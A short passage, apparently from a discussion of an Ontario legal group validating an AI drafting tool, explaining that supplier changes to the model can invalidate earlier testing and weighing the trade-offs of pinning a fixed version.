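Any change to the model, database or instructions can invalidate the claims that depend on it. The Ontario group could keep its rules for eligible requests, and its lists of authorities where the law hasn't changed, but it would have to test new memos. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the group won't know when to retest. It can avoid this by approving only a fixed version of the tool, although it would then have to wait for improvements and security fixes.
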